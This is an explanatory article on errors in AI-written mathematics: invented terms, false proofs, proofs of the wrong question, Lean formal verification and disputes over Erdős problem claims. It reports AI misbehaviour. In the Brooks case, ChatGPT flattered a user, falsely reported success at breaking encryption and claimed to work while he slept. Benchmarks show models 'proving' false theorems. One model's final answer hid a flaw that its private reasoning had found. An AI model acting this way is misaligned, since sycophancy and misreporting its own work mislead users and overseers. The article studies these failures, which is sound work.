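# Invented terms, false proofs and unreadable proofs in AI-generated mathematics, and how to detect them

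## What a proof must do, and how Lean checks one

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a lot of mathematics, including proofs of statements that mathematicians had tried for decades to settle. Some of this mathematics is wrong, and the errors are rarely obvious. A model may use a technical term that has no definition, cite a theorem that does not exist, skip the step on which the rest of the proof depends, or answer an easier question than the one the user asked. Proofs that a computer has checked step by step and found valid, but that no person can yet explain, became a different pressing problem in 2026. Telling good output from bad takes some knowledge of what mathematicians want from a proof and how they check one.

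### The two jobs of a proof

A proof is an argument that derives a new statement, the theorem, from statements mathematicians already accept. It must establish that the theorem is true in every case the theorem covers, not only in those someone has tried. Mathematicians also want a proof to explain why the theorem is true, but an argument can do either without the other.

*The Wandering Must Continue* (2026), an essay on pure mathematics and AI, illustrates the gap with the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. Adding them one at a time proves that the total is 5050 but teaches very little. Another way is to write the numbers in a row, write them again underneath in reverse order, and add each column (1 + 100, 2 + 99, and so on). Each of the hundred columns sums to 101, so the two rows together total 10,100 and a single row totals half of that. The same argument shows that the numbers from 1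 to any n sum to n(n + 1)/2, whereas someone adding by hand would have to start again for each n. In philosophy, D'Alessandro's *Explanation in Mathematics* discusses what separates a proof that explains its result from one that only proves it.

Mathematicians argued over the point long before language models. The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by having a computer work through thousands of cases, which caused controversy. Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* attributed the controversy to people wanting a proof they could understand as well as the knowledge that the theorem was true, rather than to doubt about the theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, remarked in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that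 people were very upset at first, but that the theorem is now in the textbooks.

Nearly every proof in a journal or textbook is an *informal proof*, written in ordinary mathematical prose for human readers. Its author leaves out steps that a trained reader can supply and cites earlier theorems by name. A *formal proof* includes every step. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives a definition that dates back about a century to David Hilbert. Under this definition, a formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, "A" and "A implies B". Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article with proofs in that style. They would be enormously long, and hardly anyone could read them. In practice, a formal proof is one written in a computer language so that a program can check every step.

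Informal proofs omit steps by design, so the written text alone can't make them reliable. Thurston thought people are poor at checking whether a proof is formally correct but rather good at sensing where an argument is weak, and that mathematics is reliable because experts think critically about ideas. This process can take time. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and newspapers around the world announced his success before a reviewer found a serious flaw that took Wiles another year to repair.

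Wiles could make the repair because he understood the argument. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, generalised the point in a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive's *Discussion* (2025), writing that a human proof has more evidence behind it than its text contains. Authors can often supply a missing argument when asked, and the theorem often turns out to be true even when the written proof has a mistake. A reader of machine-written text cannot assume that the same understanding lies behind it.

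### Why good writing stopped being evidence

A language model produces a proof like any other text, one small piece at a time, each a likely continuation of what came before, based on patterns learned from its training text. Developers then train the model further to give answers that pass various tests, and current models produce long stretches of working before the final version. Both make correct proofs much more common, but neither adds a step that blocks every sentence that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, calls generative AI "ungrounded" because it optimises for the appearance of a satisfactory output rather than the property that appearance is supposed to indicate.

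The Fields medallist Terence Tao told Live Science that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, and would emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. Editors could once learn a good deal about a doubtful manuscript from a quick look at the prose, before spending days on the argument. A model's spelling, grammar and formatting are close to flawless whether or not the mathematics is sound.

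According to Tao's essay, the difficult parts of a human-written proof usually leave traces, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma (a small auxiliary theorem) or a change of notation. Tao calls these traces "natural friction", and readers can use them to see where to slow down. But AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and rush or even obscure the new and interesting ones. A very polished text can therefore be harder to check than a clumsy one, because every line seems to deserve the same attention.

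In 2025, Riehl reported in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that chatbots tended to answer Riehl's technical questions with clearly articulated arguments that were correct on standard topics but subtly wrong at the edge of current research. Every model Riehl tried made the same mistake, treating idempotents (operations that have the same effect whether performed once or twice) as if they behaved in certain infinite-dimensional structures as they do in ordinary ones. Specialists know this to be false. The example shows why readers need some test other than style, though it is no guide to how often today's far stronger models go wrong.

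### A false proof about prime numbers

A small example shows how such an error can sit in a text. A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide. Consider this short proof:

> *Claim.* For every whole number n ≥ 0, the number n² + n + 41 is prime.
>
> *Proof.* For n = 0, 1, 2 and 3 the formula gives 41, 43, 47 and 53, which are prime. Direct calculation confirms the same for every n up to 39, where the value is 1601. The general case follows by a standard argument.

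The calculations are right. The formula, which essentially goes back to Leonhard Euler, does give forty primes in a row. But at n = 40 it gives 1600 + 40 + 41 = 1681, which is 41 × 41. The claim is about every n, so this one counterexample disproves it.

The proof fails in its last sentence, which appeals to "a standard argument". In mathematics, that phrase usually marks a step that anyone in the field could fill in. The natural candidate here is induction, which proves a claim for the first number and then proves that whenever the claim holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. Going from n to n + 1 raises the value of the formula by 2n + 2, so an induction would have to show that if n² + n + 41 is prime, it stays prime after one adds 2n + 2. No fact about prime numbers guarantees this, and it is false at n = 39, because 1601 is prime but 1601 + 80 = 1681 is not. The proof's forty successful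 checks establish nothing about the forty-first case, and the phrase "a standard argument" was used in place of the entire proof.

A reader could have caught the error by searching for a counterexample or by asking for the missing step. Searching for a counterexample works only when the claim is false. If the claim had been true, the search would have found nothing, even though the proof had the same gap. Asking for the missing step exposes the gap in either case, but it takes more skill, and in a long paper the reader must first notice which of several hundred routine-looking phrases the proof depends on.

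Rewriting the formula as n(n + 1) + 41 explains why it fails when n is 40, while calculating the value, 1681, only shows that it does. At n = 40, the rewritten formula gives 40 × 41 + 41, which equals 41 × 41.

### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks formal proofs. *Lean*, which is also a programming language, is the one mathematicians use most. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Its main library of definitions and theorems, *Mathlib*, dates from 2017 and now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Human experts review what goes into it. Someone whose proof needs a well-known inequality can cite it from Mathlib instead of proving it again. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives Mathlib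 as the main reason for choosing Lean over its rivals.

The claim about primes takes one line of Lean, and its refutation takes another:

```
import Mathlib
def AlwaysPrime : Prop := ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41)
theorem refuted : ¬ AlwaysPrime := fun h => absurd (h 40) (by norm_num)
```

The first line loads Mathlib, which supplies the definition of a prime number. The line beginning with "def" gives the name AlwaysPrime to the claim that for every natural number n, the number n² + n + 41 is prime. The word "Prop" marks it as a proposition, something one might prove or disprove. This line contains no proof. Lean accepts it because it is well-formed, even though the claim is false.

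The line beginning with "theorem" has two parts, separated by ":=". The first is the *formal statement*, the sentence that the author sets out to prove, which here is that AlwaysPrime is not true. The second is the proof, which starts by assuming that h is a proof of AlwaysPrime. Applying h to 40 then shows that 1681 is prime, but arithmetic shows that it is not, which is a contradiction. The arithmetic is done by "norm_num", one of Lean's *tactics*, which are small programs that construct pieces of a proof so that the author need not spell them out.

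An author who tried to prove AlwaysPrime itself would get stuck at the step the informal proof failed to justify, because Lean has no command for "a standard argument". The closest is `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean flags any theorem that contains it as incomplete.

When someone compiles a file like this one, Lean first translates the text into its underlying logic, expanding the notation and filling in details that the author left implicit. The tactics then run, and each produces a *proof term*, a complete record of a piece of reasoning in that logic. Finally the *kernel* checks the proof terms and decides whether Lean accepts the theorem. According to the Lean manual, the kernel "does nothing other than check proof terms". A fault in norm_num could make it build a bad proof term, but the kernel would reject it. People therefore have to trust only a small part of Lean.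 Breitner (2026), one of Lean's developers, still recommends in *Riemann con leche* running important proofs through several independently written checkers, since the kernel, like any software, can have bugs.

"It compiles" therefore means different things for different files. If a file contains only a statement, it means the statement is grammatical. If the file contains a theorem with a complete proof, it means the kernel has accepted a proof of exactly that formal statement, based on the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, warns that people often use "theorem" for both the statement and the proof, while Lean keeps the two separate.

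No proof assistant can check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician had in mind. If it does not, the result is a *misformalisation*, and Lean may accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Somebody therefore has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. This is still much less work than checking the whole proof. As Riehl points out in Scientific American, a reader of a formal proof needs to understand only the terms in the theorem's statement, because the machine checks the logic. Files written by an AI system need further tests, because the system may have found a way to make an unproved theorem look proved.

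### AI mathematics in December 2026

The errors in the cases below come from a technology that has become extremely good at mathematics. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by December 2026, AI systems and people working closely with them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. AI has also taken over much of the labour of formal proof. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. An AI system's translation of informal mathematics into a formal language is called *autoformalisation*. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that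 solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, and attached a Lean proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

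## An invented theory in a chatbot conversation, 2025

A single number can refute the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, but a chatbot can also help someone produce pages of mathematics that contain no definite claim. This happened to Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto who had not finished high school. In May 2025 he spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT, and came to believe that it had helped him discover a new kind of mathematics. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (Hill and Freedman, 2025), published in The New York Times, reconstructs the conversation from a transcript of more than 3,000 pages. Brooks has since sued OpenAI (Milton, 2026, *Man vs. Machine*).

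### From pi to "chronoarithmics"

After his eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about memorising 300 digits of pi, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. The conversation moved on to number theory and physics. Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, identified this as the point where ChatGPT went from giving fairly accurate answers to flattering Brooks. His remark was a loose comparison, with no equation or method to assess.

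Brooks next had a vague idea about "temporal math", which ChatGPT called revolutionary. The idea needed another name because temporal logic, the study of statements whose truth can change over time, is an existing field. According to Futurism, Brooks and ChatGPT settled on "chronoarithmics", partly for its "strong, clear identity". ChatGPT then asked whether Brooks was ready to start framing the core principles under the new name. Mathematicians usually name an object only after they notice that it keeps turning up and write down exactly what it is.

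The main principle of chronoarithmics was that numbers are not static but can "emerge" over time to reflect dynamic values. ChatGPT proposed uses for it in logistics, cryptography, astronomy and quantum physics, and later in a levitation machine. Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote programs to attack the standard encryption that protects payments and private messages. The first programs were real and made little progress. After that, ChatGPT simply reported success, and at one point claimed to be working on the problem while Brooks slept, which it could not do.

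On ChatGPT's advice, Brooks warned security professionals and government agencies about the danger. Only one person answered, a mathematician at a US federal agency, who asked for proof that the attacks worked. The request was sensible because a sceptic can test a claim to break a code without understanding the theory behind it. Some widely used encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. To test a claim to break it, the sceptic can multiply two large primes in private, hand over the product, ask for the factors and check the answer with a single multiplication.

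Brooks had doubts and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the full chats, as Fortune (2025) reported. In Adler's analysis, which Futurism also covered, over 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and over 90% affirmed his uniqueness. These figures measure the tone of the replies rather than the quality of the mathematics, but they explain why asking again didn't help. ChatGPT would probably have reassured Brooks whether his idea was good or bad, so he couldn't learn from its reassurance which it was.

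### Testing a new term or an analogy

The Times asked Terence Tao whether the ideas had any merit. Tao said a new way of thinking could in principle solve cryptographic puzzles like these, but he found neither the formulas nor the programs convincing. The text mixed the precise technical meanings of terms with their informal ones, which Tao said "raises red flags for a mathematician".

A reader with much less training than Tao can look for the same fault by replacing the suspicious term with its definition everywhere it occurs, and repeating this until only established terms remain. If the result is a statement that somebody could prove or disprove, the term is meaningful.

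New terms are often harmless. Suppose someone calls a whole number n *mellow* if n² + n + 41 is prime, and claims that every number from 0 to 39 is mellow. Replacing the word with its definition gives Euler's observation that n² + n + 41 is prime for all forty of these numbers, which is true and which anyone can check. The word is silly, but it only abbreviates a longer phrase. A correct proof from an AI system may contain a lot of new notation like this, which makes it slow to read but not wrong.

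Chronoarithmics cannot be applied to specific numbers, because ChatGPT's description of numbers that "emerge" does not let a reader tell whether 7 has emerged yet or what the sum of two emerging numbers would be. If an emerging number is just a quantity that changes with time, which mathematicians call a function of time, then claims about it can be checked. But functions of time are centuries old, and renaming them does not help break a code. A research-level proof that relies on an invented lemma has a similar gap.

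Misuse of an established term is harder to spot, because a quick search will find a real definition. For example, mathematicians say that *almost all* whole numbers are not prime, meaning that the proportion of primes among the numbers up to N shrinks towards zero as N grows. Someone who took the phrase in its everyday sense might conclude that the primes eventually run out. Replacing the phrase with its definition shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. It is also false, since Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes.

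Analogies need a slightly different test, because a theory like Brooks's can spread from one subject to another without anyone stating a theorem in either. Some analogies are real mathematics. If each positive number is matched with its logarithm, multiplication corresponds to addition, because log(ab) = log a + log b, and larger numbers have larger logarithms. Facts about sums therefore turn into facts about products. For example, the average of two numbers lies between them. The average of log a and log b is log √(ab), so √(ab) lies between a and b.

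In the logarithm example, we know which objects correspond, which theorem carries over, and why the correspondence preserves it. Anyone proposing an analogy should be able to explain the same things. A defender of chronoarithmics would have to say what an emerging number corresponds to in a cipher, and prove a theorem about emerging numbers that yields a faster way to find the key. Nobody can prove such a theorem without a definition of an emerging number.

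### Models that agree with false theorems

A second model helped Brooks stop believing the theory. He described it and its supposed powers to Google's Gemini, which rated the chance of it being true as "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks then shared this assessment with ChatGPT, which after a long exchange produced a reply acknowledging that the discoveries were not real.

Gemini had read a summary of some fantastic claims all at once, without the weeks of conversation that led up to them, and had not checked a proof. Seeing the claims without that history seems to have mattered more than which company made the model. Hill and Freedman gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from the ongoing conversation, fewer than 20 messages at a time, and asked each for the next reply. Both answered much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation the excerpt came from.

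Researchers call this tendency to go along with a user's mistakes *sycophancy*. Chronoarithmics was too vague to measure it well because it had no exact statement for a model to get wrong. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) collected more than 600 problems from 2025 school mathematics competitions and had the model GPT-5-mini rewrite them as precise theorems that looked plausible but were false. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad then refined the wording and removed any that were meaningless or too easy to catch, which left 504.

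One of the original problems gives the coordinates of six points and asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon with those points as its corners. The altered version asks for a proof that the difference is 40, when it is 44. Another original problem asks for all the functions that satisfy a certain equation. Its altered version asks for a proof that a function other than zero satisfies it, though none does.

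The ten models tested received only the false statement and a request to prove it. A response counted as sycophantic if the model missed the flaw and gave a "proof". GPT-5-mini also classified the responses, by majority vote over three attempts, and agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample. GPT-5 did best, "proving" 29.0% of the false theorems, compared with 37.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

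Lack of ability explains part of this. On the problems that called for a proof, GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of the false versions when it had failed to solve the original, compared with 21.5% when it had solved it. The second figure is more worrying, because in those cases GPT-5 could prove the true theorem and still "proved" a false variant. Petrov and colleagues also tried to make a false theorem appear to be the model's own. They asked the model to propose a theorem, secretly replaced its answer with a false one, and then asked for a proof. Sycophancy rose by as much as 15.6 percentage points, which is a concern for anyone who develops a theory with a chatbot over many days.

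Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before trying to prove it cut its rate by 34.1 points, mostly because the model then solved the correct problem without pointing out the mistake. Further training on good responses lowered one small model's rate only from 55.6% to 51.0%. Asking models how confident they were helped little.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) repeated the experiment with research mathematics, in a test called BrokenArXiv. The test takes statements from the abstracts of recent papers and alters them so that they are false if the paper is right, for example by reversing an implication. By spring 2026 it had 87 such statements. A model does well if it recognises that a statement is false or admits that it cannot prove it, so here a higher score is better. The table compares the results with the same models' scores for proofs in the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

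| Model | USA Olympiad 2026 | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are only three points apart on the Olympiad but 34 points apart on BrokenArXiv, so skill at proving true theorems is evidently a poor guide to how a model handles false ones. GPT-5.5's result also suggests that the problem can shrink quickly from one model to the next. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the scores don't measure the performance a user would see in December 2026.

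Expert graders described such false proofs in *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs. One problem asked for a proof of a partly false theorem about minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point of a network. The grader of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer found either "made up facts" about networks or an incomplete list of cases. GPT-5 Pro identified the theorem as false but then offered a proof of a different false statement. Given a false statement in algebra, OpenAI's o3-deep-research did all the work needed to refute it but declared it correct.

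A model's final answer may even leave out a problem found in its private reasoning. Taucher (2025), in *System card*, quotes an example from Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4. The model's private reasoning concluded that a theorem could not be true, but its final answer omitted this and gave a plausible-looking proof. The user would have done better to ask first whether the theorem was true and, if not, to ask for a counterexample.

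### A checklist for would-be discoverers

By September 2025, enough people had had experiences like Brooks's that a user of the forum LessWrong wrote them a guide. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, eggsyntax (2025) lists some warning signs. One is that a model confirmed the breakthrough in a long discussion, or with its memory of earlier chats switched on. Another is that the discoverer has never published peer-reviewed work in the field. The write-up also often has new terminology, along with words such as "recursive", "fractal", "quantum" and "emergent". These signs are reasons to run some checks, but none of them proves that an idea is wrong, and eggsyntax says that the use of a model is no reason to dismiss one.

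The quickest check is to give a written account of the idea to a leading model that has never discussed it, with memory and personalisation off. In the suggested prompt, the user asks whether the work is valid and new and whether the mathematics contains errors, without hinting that they are the author. Users should decide how much weight to give the answer before they see it, and should not take a critical answer back to the first model, which will probably persuade them to dismiss it. This fits the Times experiment, in which a fresh start made the difference. But a favourable answer is weak evidence, because models have "proved" many false theorems when asked.

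The guide's next step is to state a specific, testable hypothesis, record in advance what it predicts, and run an experiment. In a footnote, eggsyntax concedes that this does not quite apply to pure mathematics, but offers no substitute. A reasonable one would be to write down a single theorem in established terms, replacing every new word with its definition, and try to prove it. Many claimed breakthroughs would fail at this step. In the comments, eggsyntax observed that people's ideas often turn out to be descriptions whose terms are too imprecise to make concrete claims about the world.

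Whatever survives should go to human experts, in the shortest and clearest version possible. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the guide, thought its rules for what counts as science were too rigid. Steiner preferred to ask whether people know the state of the art in the field they believe they have advanced. For Brooks, that would have meant learning how the encryption he had supposedly broken actually works.

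## The Erdős problems: proofs of the wrong question and of known results

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote on X that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The ten solutions were real mathematics, unlike Brooks's chronoarithmics, but other people had already published them. GPT-5 had found papers that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who keeps the list of these problems, did not know about. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Weil deleted the post.

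Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a cash prize for the first solution. Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Some are central problems of their field, while others are curiosities that nobody had looked at for decades. Erdős did not always state them clearly, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

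When Bloom's site lists a problem as "open," this means only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it," as Bloom explained in a reply quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025). Such a paper may be obscure and may never mention Erdős. A passing remark in a 1981 paper, for example, answers problem 1089, though the paper's authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question.

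The search behind Weil's post was useful. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open and asked ChatGPT, which supplied a reference. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who was on leave at OpenAI, then found published solutions to nine more. Their account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) gives all ten problem numbers and notes that mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that were already solved. Sellke's own post had said that the problems were "listed as open", a qualification that Weil left out.

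Two months later a pair of hobbyists made the same mistake. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted a GPT-5.2 proof of problem 333. Barreto believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

### Seven hundred problems, thirteen relevant answers

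Announcements like these leave out the failures, but Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) reported theirs in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. From 2 to 9 December 2025, their team at Google DeepMind ran a research agent, Aletheia, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia writes informal proofs, and its built-in AI verifier rejects the ones it classifies as wrong. Aletheia returned 212 solutions as potentially correct.

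Human mathematicians then reviewed the 212. Most were not specialists in the relevant areas, so they aimed to narrow the set quickly, and reduced it to 27. Specialists examined those 27 closely and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new. The team could not give a clear verdict on 12 of the 212, in some cases because the question was open-ended. The verdicts on the other 200 were as follows.

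| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the question Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the question Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% |

The AI verifier had passed all 200 proofs, but more than two-thirds of them were mathematically unsound. Of the 63 sound proofs, about four in five answered a different question from the one intended.

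Most of those 50 came from ambiguous conventions. Aletheia had not been given the definitions that Bloom's site uses, and it often took a technical term in a different but legitimate sense, which tended to make the problem trivial. In other cases, the site had a copying error or Erdős had misstated the problem. Problem 75, for example, asks for a certain kind of infinite network. In a 1995 paper, Erdős left out a condition on how many points the network has, although two of his other papers state the problem correctly. Aletheia solved the version on the site, which was not trivial, and the team learned only from outside experts that it was the wrong version.

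After the team checked their history, only four of the 13 relevant answers counted as new, and two of those solved only part of a problem. For five of the others, Aletheia had found a published solution. For the remaining four, it had apparently worked out a solution that people later found in the literature. The team had at one stage counted nine new answers, and the count was still five when the paper first appeared, as the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) records. The team's experts thought that none of the four would make a research paper by itself and that some were at the level of student exercises.

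Problem 397 shows how little "open" can mean. Write C(n) for the number of ways to choose n objects from 2n, so that C(2) = 6, C(3) = 20, C(4) = 70 and C(6) = 924. The problem asks whether there are only finitely many ways to make two products of such numbers equal without using any number twice. Aletheia gave a formula that produces infinitely many, and the first is

C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49).

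Dividing both sides by C(49) confirms this. C(50) is 3.96 times C(49), so the left becomes 20 × 70 × 3.96 and the right becomes 6 × 924, and both equal 5,544. The solution is correct and answers the question Erdős asked. But the question is essentially the same as Problem 3 from the first day of China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, which one person on a problem-solving forum had called "too easy".

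It is unclear whether Aletheia remembered that solution or found it independently. The team searched the logs of its reasoning and saw no sign that it had looked anything up, but the logs don't record what a model absorbed in training. Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for the danger that a model reproduces something it learned from the literature without giving credit. But a model can evidently also arrive at somebody else's idea independently. Aletheia's construction for Problem 935 matched one that Wouter van Doorn, a regular on Bloom's site, had posted on another problem's page on 20 November 2025. That was too late to be in the training data, and the logs showed that Aletheia had not opened the page.

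Graders did not always agree on whether a proof was correct. Five mathematicians graded the original solution to problem 1051, probably the most interesting of the four new solutions. One step relied on "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences", which four graders thought was standard enough and the fifth did not. They never agreed, and the paper prints a solution from a different run instead.

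### Problem 124: a valid proof of the easy version

On 30 November 2025, news spread that Harmonic's AI system Aristotle had proved problem 124 in Lean. The proof was valid. Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev wrote that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute", but mathematicians were less excited.

The problem concerns the powers of some chosen whole numbers, called bases, which are all at least 3. If the bases are 3, 4 and 7, the lists of powers are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, then 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, then 1, 7, 49 and so on. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, with each entry used at most once. The bases must be chosen so that the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

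The answer is yes, and the proof is short. We merge the lists in increasing order, which gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Suppose the entries so far add up to S, and every number from 0 to S is a sum of some of them. If the next entry x is at most S + 1, then adding x to those sums gives every number from x to S + x, which leaves no gap. So we only need to show that x is always at most S + 1. For a base d, the powers used so far are 1, d, d² and so on up to some d^(m−1), and they add up to (d^m − 1)/(d − 1). The next power, d^m, is at least x, because x is the smallest entry left. The used powers of d therefore add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Summing over all the bases and using the condition on the fractions gives S ≥ x − 1, as required.

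The argument about gaps is a known result called Brown's criterion. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from that criterion. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle solved the problem within hours.

The harder version excludes the number 1 or, more generally, every power below a chosen one. With bases 3, 4 and 7, the merged list begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and no sum gives 1, 2, 5 or 6. The proof above fails here because it needs an unbroken run from the start, and the question becomes whether every large enough number is a sum. A common factor among the bases can rule this out. If every base is even, for example, every sum is even, whereas the easy version can use 1s to make odd numbers. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, part of a library of formal statements,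 lists the two versions as separate theorems and credits Aristotle with the easy one.

Bloom set out the history in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum. The harder version comes from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three co-authors, while the easy one appears in two fairly obscure collections of problems published in 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version both times and miswritten it. Bloom wrote that Aristotle had proved something Erdős did ask "in at least one source", but that it was about as hard as a competition problem. Although it had been open for nearly 30 years, Bloom had not seriously tried it and saw little reason to think anyone else had.

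### Old ideas in the Astra proofs

By the summer of 2026 AI had also solved well-known Erdős problems. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, problem 90, which dated from 1946. On 1 August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of its Astra model, including ones that settled problems 146, 180 and 183. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom describes problems 90, 146 and 183 as famous in their fields, with many papers on each, and calls their solution "a watershed moment". All ten Astra results came with Lean proofs, and the dispute that followed was about credit.

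One of the ten concerns how densely equal balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. The standard way to prove an upper limit uses an auxiliary function, called a Cohn–Elkies function, that must satisfy certain conditions. Stephen D. Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, read as far as the second page of OpenAI's paper. That page applies the Mellin transform, which rewrites a function in terms of powers of its variable, to Cohn–Elkies functions. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, objects that the paper presents this as its first new idea, although he and Henry Cohn had used it in Section 5 of a 2016 paper. A Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" returned that 2016 paper as the first hit.

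In *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Miller told Scientific American that the pattern seemed systematic. The same article reports a milder complaint about the first known *non-sofic group*, a system of symmetries that rearrangements of finite sets cannot approximate. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, found that the key step of the proof combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute those ideas in the paper, and objected instead to the publicity. The announcement originally said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", but OpenAI later changed the wording.

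An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper. On 16 August Miller added a note saying that OpenAI had still not answered him. Miller wrote that OpenAI did not cite the 2016 paper, but flyingpenguin's *ThanksNOTgiving*, a blog post otherwise hostile to OpenAI, says that OpenAI's paper cites it once, for a preliminary step. They may have read different versions. A citation for a preliminary step would not answer Miller's objection, which is about who had the main idea.

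Miller also believes that Astra must have learned the idea from the 2016 paper during training. That is plausible, but problem 935 shows that a matching idea doesn't prove copying. Either way, I don't think it affects who deserves credit.

A mathematician who rediscovers a published argument is still expected to cite it, and a search of a few seconds would have found this one. The theorem is still true and the bound is still new despite the missing citation, and Miller was "deeply impressed" by the result.

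### Checking the question, the literature and the ideas

Lean could not have caught any of this, because a formal proof of the easy version of problem 124 is still valid, and so is one built on an uncredited idea. Within an hour of the news about problem 124, Kevin Buzzard had asked on the forum for checks that the formal statement matched what Erdős meant and that nobody had already solved the problem. The Astra dispute is a reason for a third check, finding out where the main ideas came from.

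Checking the question before the proof avoids studying a proof of the wrong question. Comparing the wordings everywhere Erdős posed the problem helps, and would have exposed the missing condition in problem 75. Any term with more than one accepted meaning needs a definition. Problem 741 concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, and according to Adamczewski and Bloom, an AI agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. Saying that AI "solved problem 741" is therefore close to meaningless without the definition. A very short proof of an old problem is a good reason to recheck the wording, particularly if the proof depends on a trivial-looking case such as the number 1 in problem 124. Formal statements can also introduce errors.

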